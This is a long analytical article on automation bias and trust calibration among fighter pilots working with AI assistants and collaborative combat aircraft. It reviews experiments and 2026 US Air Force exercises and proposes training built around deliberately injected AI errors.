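When engineers release a correction, the instructor should leave the guidance on missile radars unchanged until the new version has passed its tests. If the new version labels 198 of 200 missile radars correctly, pilots can compare that result with the old one and practise accepting labels they had learned to question.

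## Differences between novice and experienced pilots

A lieutenant with 100 hours in fighters and an instructor with 1,200 may accept the same wrong label from an AI for different reasons. The lieutenant may not know what a missile radar's signal should look like, while the instructor may know but glance at the reading and see what the label suggested. No published experiment appears to have compared how often novice and experienced fighter pilots accept wrong advice from an AI. Scielzo and Lin put pilots and novices in their simulator but compared only their attitudes and comments, and the pilots were about 17 years older on average.

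### Three kinds of experience

A pilot can be experienced in flying and combat, in using automation, or in working with a particular AI assistant, and may have one kind of experience without the others. A veteran may be using the squadron's new assistant for the first time, while a recent graduate may have used AI every day since school but never identified a radar under pressure.

| Experience | How it could help | How it could harm |
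|---|---|---|
| Flying and tactics | Recognising an implausible recommendation, such as a truck-mounted radar in the middle of a lake | Dismissing advice that is surprising but correct |
| Automation in general | Knowing that software can be wrong without any warning | Accepting advice out of habit after years with reliable autopilots |
| The particular AI | Knowing which labels tend to be wrong, and when | Checking less after a long run of correct labels, or relying on knowledge that an update has made obsolete |

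Military crews have trusted automation both too much and too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Crews had an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as an example of the opposite mistake. According to the paper, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

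### Skill without the AI

How much a pilot should rely on an assistant depends partly on how well the pilot would do alone. In *Optimisation cognitive de la prise de décision dans les systèmes fortement automatisés*, Hurault, Froger and colleagues (2025) measured this with 70 aircrew from French fighter squadrons, who received no AI advice. Each read a briefing that gave the type of target, a landmark, the target's position relative to the landmark and the direction of attack. They then watched a ten-second video of a dive towards a target and had to fire only if all four details matched.

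The 39 experts, who averaged about 1,180 hours in fighters, correctly decided whether to fire 72.8% of the time. The 31 less experienced aircrew, who averaged about 97 hours, were right 54.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, since half the videos called for firing. After about 45 minutes of practice on 120 videos with feedback, they improved to 61.5%, closing more than a third of the gap. But no group took the second test without practising, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task.

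Suppose both groups had an assistant that was right 70% of the time, made its mistakes independently of theirs and left them no time to check. It would be right in about 66% of its disagreements with the less experienced aircrew but only about 47% of its disagreements with experts, so the less experienced aircrew should usually follow it and the experts should usually trust their own judgment. If the assistant improved to 85%, it would be right in 68% of its disagreements with experts, and an expert who kept overruling it would be too self-confident. An instructor therefore can't tell from acceptance rates alone which pilot relies on the assistant too much.

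The experts' advantage was greatest when the right decision was to hold fire. They may have had more practice at this than at firing. Before the experiment, the researchers collected accounts of operations from 16 experienced aircrew. Of the 34 accounts that mentioned a decision about whether to fire, 28 ended without a shot. Such experience might help a pilot resist a false hostile label but be less useful when the assistant wrongly labels a threat as harmless.

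### Experienced pilots and wrong advice

People who are skilled at a task can still follow bad advice about it. CSET warns that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in both naive and expert users, and went on to reach a pessimistic conclusion about training.

Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, published in 2001 as *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches, most of them with ice on the wings or the tailplane. The location matters because a wing stall and a tailplane stall call for largely opposite control movements. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do. The aid was right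 70% of the time.

| Information | Stalls |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Wrong | 89% |

At these rates, an aid that was right 70% of the time would raise the overall share of stalls from 30% to about 39%. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to keep the share at 30%, the same as with no aid. A 30% error rate means about six errors in 20 approaches, so the pilots should have had several chances to discover that the aid made mistakes.

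Sarter and Schroeder also found that wrong information harmed pilots' performance more when the icing was unfamiliar. Each pilot flew in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so differences in total flying hours can't explain this. Knowledge of the particular problem seems to have helped. Similarly, a fighter pilot with thousands of hours might be good at questioning labels for common radars but still be misled by a wrong label for a rare one.

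The experiment had no novices, so it doesn't show whether experience made the pilots any less vulnerable than they would otherwise have been.

### The pull-down effect

The pull-down effect is the spread of distrust from an unreliable aid to reliable ones. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to form a single opinion of the whole system instead of judging each aid separately.

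With only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system, so researchers tried adding more. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved performance, but people still largely treated the aids as one system. In a later experiment with eight gauges, a single unreliable aid was enough to produce the effect, and false alarms produced more of it than misses did, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*

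Rice and colleagues also asked 94 people online to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. People who read this trusted the autopilot, the flaps and even the seat-back screens less than people who read about an uneventful flight. In this survey and another of 120 people about a rental car, those who said they were familiar with automation were no less prone to the effect. The only significant predictor was how negatively people felt about automation failing. Both surveys measured opinions about imaginary events, and the researchers said trained pilots might respond differently.

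According to PsyPost, Lyons and colleagues tested 13 experienced fighter pilots, some active and some retired, in an immersive cockpit simulator. The pilots had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and the F-35. In each of six scenarios, a pilot monitored four CCAs, reported any odd behaviour and chose one CCA to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable CCA, and in the other two all the CCAs worked perfectly.

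The unreliable CCA did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones, but it did increase their workload. The researchers had also given some CCAs different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, in case this helped pilots judge them separately. This had no detectable effect, though Lyons said the scenarios may have given pilots too little reason to care about the distinctions.

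If this result holds up, instructors could inject errors into one wingman without teaching pilots to distrust the rest. However, a separate study by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, found that people complied with automation more when their workload was higher. The extra work of watching a faulty wingman might therefore lead a pilot to accept the other wingmen's reports too readily, even if the pilot's trust in those wingmen hadn't changed.

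But a null result from 13 pilots doesn't show that the effect was absent. Each pilot made 24 observations of CCAs, for a total of 312, but observations from the same pilot aren't independent. If an unreliable CCA lowered trust in the others by an average of half the standard deviation of the change across pilots, a simple before-and-after comparison of 13 pilots would miss it about 60% of the time. An analysis that used every observation might do somewhat better.

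Even a precise finding of no effect wouldn't show that expertise was the reason, because no novices flew the same scenarios. The task required pilots to watch each CCA for errors, which may have made the CCAs unusually easy to judge separately. Students might have done just as well in that simulator. Fighter pilots also differ from students in age, motivation and how they were selected, so even a comparison with students would leave some doubt about what flying experience contributed. Lyons warned against relying on one small study and called for replication.

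Judging each wingman separately can also be a mistake. If all four run the same software, an error by one is evidence about the others, and a pilot who ignores it is relying on them too much. A better test of expertise would include some wingmen that share a fault and some that don't, and measure whether pilots can tell the difference.

### Knowledge of AI in general

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

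People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. They suggest beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

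However, people who changed their answers could have been following either right or wrong advice, so the lower figure for the most knowledgeable people doesn't prove that their reliance was better calibrated. There were also few people at the top of the scale, as only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison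 group, after adjusting for factors such as age and AI background.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret. The number of trials they counted is almost exactly what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether cadets used good advice better than the public did.

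Cadets knew more about AI than the public, but AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. This result is consistent with the earlier curve because the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a peak in the middle. The cadets were also better at the task itself, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to chance. Yet the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

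Military training could explain the rest, but so could selection, motivation or the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common. Cadets showed one encouraging sign of calibration, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, while the public made no such distinction.

These cadets were not pilots, and Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their education was "probably not representative of the average military right now". An instructor also cannot use a pilot's general attitude to automation to predict how much the pilot will use a particular system. In the USAARL study, people who trusted automation in general also tended to trust the system they were given, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it.

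### Familiarity with one assistant

A pilot who has used an assistant for months may know its weaknesses better than any briefing could convey, but only if it made some errors during that time.

Pilots may also interpret those errors differently over time. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents to a machine teammate that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might not lose trust in it if it did something unethical. Once they considered it mature, the same behaviour would probably lower their trust. If pilots are equally forgiving of ordinary mistakes, they may dismiss early errors as a normal part of development and fail to learn where the assistant is weak. These are predictions from interviews, so they don't show what pilots would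 do in flight.

### Different training for novices and experts

Novices may need to learn the task without the assistant before an instructor makes the assistant fail. A pilot who can't tell whether a target proposal is good won't learn much from hearing that it was bad.

The closest study is *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026). Forty military aircrew, with an average age of about 24, flew a low-altitude route in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, they received a target proposal, supposedly from an AI-enabled drone, with an image and a statement of where the target lay relative to a landmark. Half the statements were wrong. After the first flight, 18 of the aircrew spent about 45 minutes on a computer judging 160 more proposals, with feedback after each one. The other 22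 did no extra practice.

| Group | Errors on the first flight | Errors the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Extra practice | 48% | 25% |
| No extra practice | 51% | 43% |

Both groups were essentially guessing on the first flight. Practice helped considerably, and the trained aircrew also responded faster, in 6.0 seconds on average compared with 7.1 for the others. But Hurault and colleagues did not separate wrong proposals that aircrew accepted from correct ones they rejected. Half the proposals were also wrong, so aircrew had no long run of good advice that could have made them complacent. The experiment shows that brief practice can teach young aircrew to judge a drone's proposals, but not that they would keep judging them carefully once the drone was nearly always right.

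Skill alone probably isn't enough, since many of the AutoCAMS students accepted a false diagnosis despite hours of practice without the aid. A sensible course for novices might therefore start with unaided practice and then move to injected errors.

Experts can probably skip most of the unaided practice. However, they may catch an obvious error without learning anything about their own habits. In the French video task, an assistant could recommend firing when the target, the landmark and their relative positions all matched the briefing but the direction of attack was slightly off. An expert who recognised the scene might stop checking after the third match. Hurault and colleagues warn that reliance on familiar patterns can cause systematic errors, and suggest studying this with scenarios designed to trigger the wrong pattern.

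A subtle error can be too hard for anyone to catch, so instructors should first try each scenario on comparable pilots without the assistant. If 90% of pilots decide correctly unaided but only 60% do so after seeing a wrong label, the label probably misled many of those who failed. If only 55% succeed unaided, the scenario mostly tests perception. Experienced pilots also need to see some correct recommendations that look implausible. Otherwise, the training could strengthen a tendency to overrule the assistant whenever it surprises them.

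Instructors shouldn't assign pilots to a course by flight hours alone. A short unaided test on each type of target would show where an experienced pilot performs like a novice.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether pilots benefit from practising unaided before they meet injected errors. Researchers could randomly assign novices and experts either to this order or to meeting errors from the start, then test everyone weeks later with a mixture of right and wrong labels. If the benefit of practising unaided first differed between novices and experts by half a standard deviation, the experiment would need about 125 pilots in each of the four groups, or about 500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. According to Hurault and colleagues, France has fewer than 1,000 aircrew in its fighter squadrons, so several air forces would probably have to run the experiment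 together.

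## How air forces are preparing pilots to work with autonomy

In 2026, ground operators controlled the US Air Force's uncrewed wingmen in flight, and in October an F-22 pilot did so as well. The Air Force's public accounts describe tests of the aircraft and early work on tactics. They don't mention planned AI errors, or any later check on whether pilots relied on the aircraft appropriately.

Much of this preparation is either flight testing, which shows whether software carries out commands, or experimentation with tactics, which shows where uncrewed aircraft are useful. A syllabus would instead set out what every pilot must learn and how instructors will assess it. Officers have also described training they would like, but this is evidence only of their intentions.

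### Autonomy with a pilot aboard

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that software can fly while pilots sit in the cockpit, ready to take over. DARPA used it in ACE, the programme that tried to measure pilots' trust by their gaze and takeovers. VENOM is a plan to modify several ordinary F-16s in a similar way. On the February 2026 panel covered by AFA, Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center at Nellis, named VISTA and "future maybe" VENOM as ways to learn to trust autonomy under human supervision. His wording suggests that VENOM was still partly an intention, unlike the existing VISTA test programme.

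A pilot aboard VISTA can feel a late or violent turn and take the controls, which is a good way to learn how the autonomy flies and when it starts to get into trouble. But a pilot directing an uncrewed wingman from another cockpit cannot feel it turn and has only a display and a data link, so the skill of taking over in VISTA may transfer only partly. Sitting in the aircraft also gives no special help in noticing that the software has chosen the wrong target.

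### The Experimental Operations Unit

Air Combat Command's Experimental Operations Unit (EOU) at Nellis began in 2024 with the job of developing a "playbook" of tactics for using CCAs in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, flew MQ-9 drones and started the unit with an F-35 pilot. In February, he described its tactics as mostly whiteboard ideas that the unit still had to prove.

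Jensen told the AFA panel that the unit treats the autonomy much like a student pilot. It first has to stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft, then gets harder tasks as the unit gains confidence in it. The comparison is useful for deciding what to test next, but it could mislead a pilot about what the results mean. Software that passes a task students find hard may still fail an easy one. Students rarely lose basic skills such as staying in the right airspace, but a new software version might, so it has to pass the basic tests again.

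The unit wants to correct errors quickly. Ideally, according to Jensen, pilots would fly, say in the debrief what they didn't like, send the problem to the developer and have a corrected version the next morning. Jensen said this might be "a little ways off".

Fixing faults quickly could leave pilots outside the EOU less prepared. Suppose an EOU pilot discovers that a wingman chases decoys over water, and the developer fixes the fault overnight. The EOU pilot has learned something about how the autonomy fails, but a squadron pilot who receives only the corrected version has not, and may fly many good missions before meeting a different error. The Berlin students likewise met their aid's first false diagnosis after a series of correct ones.

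The Air Force could get training material from the same process by keeping the faulty versions of the software. Engineers can already swap one company's mission autonomy for another's in flight, so loading an old version into a simulator should be feasible. Squadron pilots would see errors the software really made, which would be more convincing than errors an instructor invented. The instructor would have to tell them afterwards which faults the current version no longer has.

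Epperson pointed out that a common software architecture lets the pilot's interface stay the same when the autonomy changes, so a pilot can use a new capability immediately. Pilots don't have to relearn the controls, but the autonomy's tactics may change greatly without any change on the screen. A short preflight note on what has changed and which weaknesses testers have found would help.

Someone had recently asked Jensen's unit whether it needed a guidebook and training syllabus for the tablet. The unit replied that nobody has a manual for a smartphone, and the tablet should be just as easy to use. That is a reasonable goal for an interface, but a pilot who knows how to send a wingman to attack may not know when the wingman is likely to choose the wrong target.

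The panel's moderator, Heather Penney, asked how the Air Force would train people to adapt as the autonomy advanced. "We're not there yet," Epperson replied. He expected the autonomy to change quite a bit before squadrons received it. The EOU and a test squadron at Nellis would learn how those changes affected pilots and write the lessons into the tactics. He was describing how the Air Force hoped to develop the training, so outsiders cannot yet assess it.

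### What pilots stop wanting to see

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the CCA acquisition programme, told the panel that pilots using the interface at first wanted every piece of information and control over every small thing the aircraft did. After watching it perform correctly hundreds of times in a virtual environment, they asked to see less and preferred to give broad instructions, like plays in American football. They did this especially when they had demanding tasks of their own.

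Helfrich presented this as trust developing as expected, and it may have been sensible, since a pilot who supervises every turn of four wingmen has little attention left for the fight. But the loop of good performance and reduced checking that Manzey and colleagues described would look the same. Helfrich did not say how often the autonomy erred or whether the pilots noticed, and both would be needed to tell which it was.

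If developers remove information from the display because experienced pilots no longer want it, they may remove what a pilot needs to catch an error. They could keep the display simple and leave the underlying information one tap away.

Hundreds of successful runs may also reveal little about how the autonomy performs in the conditions that matter most. Suppose a pilot watches 300 simulated missions, three of them under jamming, and the autonomy fails in 20% of missions under jamming but never otherwise. The pilot has a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing no failures. If 30 of the missions were under jamming, that chance would fall to about 0.1%. An instructor could therefore show pilots many of the autonomy's real limits just by choosing harder missions, and inject errors only for failures too rare to wait for.

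Helfrich said that both companies' mission autonomy had behaved in flight as it had in the virtual environment, though the team was still learning how to account for wind and shear. This is a good reason to trust the simulator on the behaviours they compared, but a weaker reason to trust it to show how the autonomy will respond to an enemy trying to fool it.

### The 2026 exercises and flight tests

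| Date in 2026 | Activity | Who controlled the CCA | What pilots or operators could learn about its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Exercise with a YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base | EOU operators, by laptop from the ground | How it responds to new orders during taxi and flight |
| July | Exercise with both CCA types at Creech Air Force Base | The EOU ran the exercise | How it performs outside a normal test site and near crewed aircraft |
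| Early October | Flight demonstration with one YFQ-44A | An F-22 pilot | Whether it carries out a broad tactical order as the pilot intended |
| 26 October | Flight test with two CCAs | The autonomy flew them, reportedly on general instructions from the ground | Whether two CCAs coordinate correctly |

In the April exercise, operators used a ruggedised laptop to upload mission plans, start taxi and takeoff, send new orders in flight and handle the data after the flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* quotes Jensen as saying that "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" controlled every sortie. This matters because engineers know what the software should do and may avoid the odd commands that expose its weaknesses. But the operators worked on the ground and did not have to fly a fighter at the same time. Since workload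 is one of the main reasons people stop checking automation, the exercise could reveal little about how a pilot would supervise a CCA in combat.

Helfrich defended the early flights by saying that an "85% solution" today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. He used the figure loosely, not as a measured success rate. If the Air Force intends to give pilots useful but unfinished software, it should also tell them which parts are incomplete.

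The Creech exercise ran from 20 to 24 July, according to an Air Force statement in TWZ's *Fury Loyal Wingman Arrives At Creech AFB For Agile Combat Deployment Trials* (2026). UK Defence Journal's *New American combat drones armed and flown in desert* reports that both companies' CCAs took part. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* says the exercise was mainly for building basic tactics, and that the CCAs flew several sorties and worked with crewed aircraft in the local airspace. It does not say that a fighter pilot directed any of them.

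Operational testers watched the exercise under a new procedure that lets them gather data from events run by operators. The data could help in studying reliance if the testers recorded what an operator asked for, what the CCA did and when the operator stepped in. In its account, the Air Force says the data will inform decisions about fielding the aircraft but doesn't say whether they include any of these details.

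Crewed fighters also flew beside both types of CCA during the summer, but D'Urso reports that they did not control the CCAs. Pilots who fly beside a CCA without directing it still rely on it. Jensen gave the example of a strike package of 150 aircraft, in which everyone has to trust that the autonomous ones will stay in their assigned block of airspace. Many more pilots than the few who direct CCAs may therefore need training on the limits of flight autonomy.

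An F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone by tablet on 21 October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In the October demonstration a year later, an F-22 pilot gave what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives" to a YFQ-44A. The CCA's software determined how to follow them as the aircraft flew manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks.

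Broad orders save the pilot work but make errors harder to recognise. If the order is to turn north, the pilot can see within seconds whether the CCA has obeyed. But if the order is to attack a group of enemy aircraft, a turn away from them might be a mistake or a good tactic. A pilot would need experience of both to tell the difference, and one demonstration with one CCA can't provide much of that experience.

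On 26 October, two of Anduril's CCAs flew together over the Nevada Test and Training Range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software flew them in formation and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. An AI-generated summary attached to *FQ-44A Fury* (Karaiosifidis, 2026), a Greek article about the test, says that an operator on the ground gave general instructions, but this detail is uncertain because it comes from the summary rather than the article itself.

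Coordinated CCAs create a new verification problem. Two human wingmen who both call a contact hostile may have judged it separately, but two CCAs may be running the same software on shared data, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. A pilot has to know where each aircraft got its information before counting a second report as confirmation.

The Air Force has also begun firing missiles from CCAs at digital targets. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that Anduril's aircraft did this in July and General Atomics' in November. The Air Force ordered production of both types in June and wants more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade, which leaves limited time to develop pilot training.

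Both types are due to take part in Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise, in December 2026, according to *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026). The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would not discuss test plans beforehand and would give only "limited details" afterwards. Readers could learn little about reliance from a report that the CCAs completed their missions. They could learn more from how often the CCAs did something wrong, how often a person noticed, and how often a person interrupted them when they were right.

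### Debriefing an aircraft that cannot answer

After a training flight, pilots can keep asking a human wingman why he or she did something until they find the cause. Jensen wants to do the same with CCAs. He told the AFA panel that the cause might be an error of perception, decision or execution.

Suppose a CCA attacks a decoy. It may have mistaken the decoy for a radar, recognised the decoy but judged it worth attacking, or chosen a real radar and flown to the wrong place. A pilot who learns only that the CCA attacked a decoy can't tell whether to check its identifications, priorities or position next time.

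In early debriefs, software engineers searched the code to find out what the autonomy had done and why, which Jensen said would never work in a pilots' debrief. The unit has been working with MIT Lincoln Laboratory and others on better tools, and Jensen would like to be able to ask a large language model these questions. Helfrich's team is using its mission autonomy laboratory to find out which commands and parts of the software's logic it can extract for this purpose.

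A good debriefing tool could help pilots form accurate expectations of the autonomy much faster than they would just by flying. But a language model that explains the autonomy's actions can make things up, so the tool should also show the recorded sensor data and commands.

Whoever controls the CCA next also needs the information from the debrief. Jensen expects dozens of people to interact with one CCA during a day, and the panel discussed handing it from one crewed aircraft to another. A pilot who takes over a CCA in the afternoon may not know that it failed to follow two orders in the morning. Whoever hands over control should therefore briefly warn the next person about recent errors, much as a departing crew would report a faulty radio.

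### Building trust and calibrating it

The officers on the AFA panel mostly described trust as something to build. Epperson said it came from repeated practice, or "sets and reps", and wanted the EOU to establish a baseline of trust that could spread through the force before CCAs entered service. Jensen said people come to trust a CCA when it repeatedly does what they expect. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) similarly describes the Air Force's task as making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents through new doctrine, training and permissions.

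Building trust means raising it, whereas calibrating trust means matching it to what the AI can do, which may require raising it for some tasks and lowering it for others. Both call for more trust when people start out trusting good autonomy too little, like the pilots who wanted to control every detail of a CCA. The goals differ once trust is already high enough, or when the autonomy is good at holding formation but poor at identifying targets.

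Repeated practice can help pilots calibrate their reliance on the AI, depending on what they practise. If every mission goes well, they learn that the AI usually works but don't learn when it fails. They also need some missions in which it fails, and a debrief that connects the failure to conditions they can recognise. As trust spreads through the force, an air force could easily overlook the risk that squadron pilots may adopt the EOU's good opinion of the aircraft without the experience of its mistakes that justified or qualified that opinion.

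Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, argued for simulations and exercises at a roundtable in July 2026, saying, "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time." *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026), an article on the defence news site C4ISRNET, reports that Kendall considers simulators with human pilots the best way to learn to use collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) because they allow more trials. The pilots sit in separate cockpits, see simulated threats and friendly aircraft, and fight a battle together.

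Kendall said that in such simulations, the side with CCAs easily beat the side without them and lost no crewed fighters. A pilot who refused to use aircraft that effective would be making a serious mistake. But the result does not show that pilots catch the aircraft's errors, and it could be too optimistic if the simulated autonomy is more reliable than the real autonomy. C4ISRNET does not report how often the simulated CCAs made mistakes.

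Kendall also described a flight in an F-16 that AI could control. The testers collected data in flight, ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software, and flew again the next day. The simulations improve the software but give pilots no practice. Pilots could still learn a lot if they saw both the original error and the attempt to fix it.

Kendall worried that the Air Force might treat early setbacks in Red Flag, its main air-combat exercise, as a reason to "retreat" from CCAs. Some setbacks are likely even if the aircraft are good, so an air force that expected none would probably be disappointed for no good reason. A CCA that did its job properly on 95% of sorties would have a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20.

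Error injection might help with Kendall's worry as well as with over-reliance. In the larger Berlin experiment, a second false diagnosis lowered students' trust less than the first. Pilots who had already seen CCAs fail in a simulator might be less shocked by a failure in Red Flag and more willing to ask what caused it. But losing less trust is only useful if the failure was ordinary, since pilots should want the aircraft grounded if it revealed a serious fault.

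Another way to keep trust in line with performance is to give the AI only tasks whose results people can check. Major General Luke Cropsey, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, argued that when AI is used narrowly, operators still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like. This approach would suit the first months with a new assistant, but it becomes harder to apply as the assistant improves, because the most valuable advice may be something the pilot would not have thought of.

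### Europe and the Asia-Pacific

In Sweden, Saab and the German company Helsing announced in June 2025 that Helsing's Centaur AI had flown a Gripen E fighter in three tests, with a pilot aboard. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft for combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The third test was against a real Gripen D.

The Gripen flights were tests of the AI, not a training course, but they raise an unusual problem for reliance because the same software flies the aircraft into firing position and recommends firing. The attack may seem to the pilot to be going to plan even if the software has misidentified the target. Pilots training for this role would need to practice checking the target for themselves, however well the software is flying.

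Australia has tested Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 with crewed aircraft. In December 2025, an MQ-28 fired a missile at a target drone while an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft supervised it and authorised the shot. The crew of an F/A-18F fighter flew with the MQ-28 and provided the targeting data, but did not control it.

Under this arrangement, the fighter crew has to know that an error in their own data could send the MQ-28 after the wrong aircraft, and that the operator in the E-7A might take the MQ-28's response as a sign that the data were good. A useful simulator session would put the fighter crew and the operator together and insert a wrong track to see whether either questioned it.

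An experiment by French researchers came closer than either of these flight tests to training aircrew with deliberate AI errors. In virtual reality, 40 young aircrew judged target proposals from a supposed AI drone. The experiment was not part of a squadron syllabus.

Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a new fighter through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), with the aim of bringing it into service in 2035. France, Germany and Spain planned to field a fighter and uncrewed aircraft around 2040 through the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). These schedules give the air forces time to decide what to teach pilots about the autonomy, but plans to build uncrewed aircraft are not evidence that any such teaching has begun.

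### A syllabus with scheduled errors

Neither the Air Force's accounts of the April and July exercises nor the officers on the AFA panel described a syllabus that schedules AI errors and later tests pilots' reliance. This is only weak evidence that no such syllabus exists, because press releases seldom include lesson plans and an air force has good reason to keep its AI's weaknesses from an enemy. Classified or unpublished training may well include planned errors.

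The EOU already has experienced operators, simulations, a growing record of real software faults and some early debriefing concepts, which is much of what it would need to test this kind of training. It could introduce three or four faults from older versions of the software into simulator missions, then several weeks later compare the pilots who flew them with others who had trained only on autonomy that worked properly.

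Instructors could also expose pilots to some AI failures in flight. In a training flight with simulated weapons and digital targets, an instructor could mislabel a digital target without endangering anyone. The instructor should never falsify the real position of a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) or its distance from other aircraft, because a pilot who believed the error might collide with the CCA.

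An air force could publish its results without revealing the faults it used in training by reporting only over-reliance, under-reliance and response times for trained and untrained pilots. Other air forces could then judge whether the training was worth adopting.
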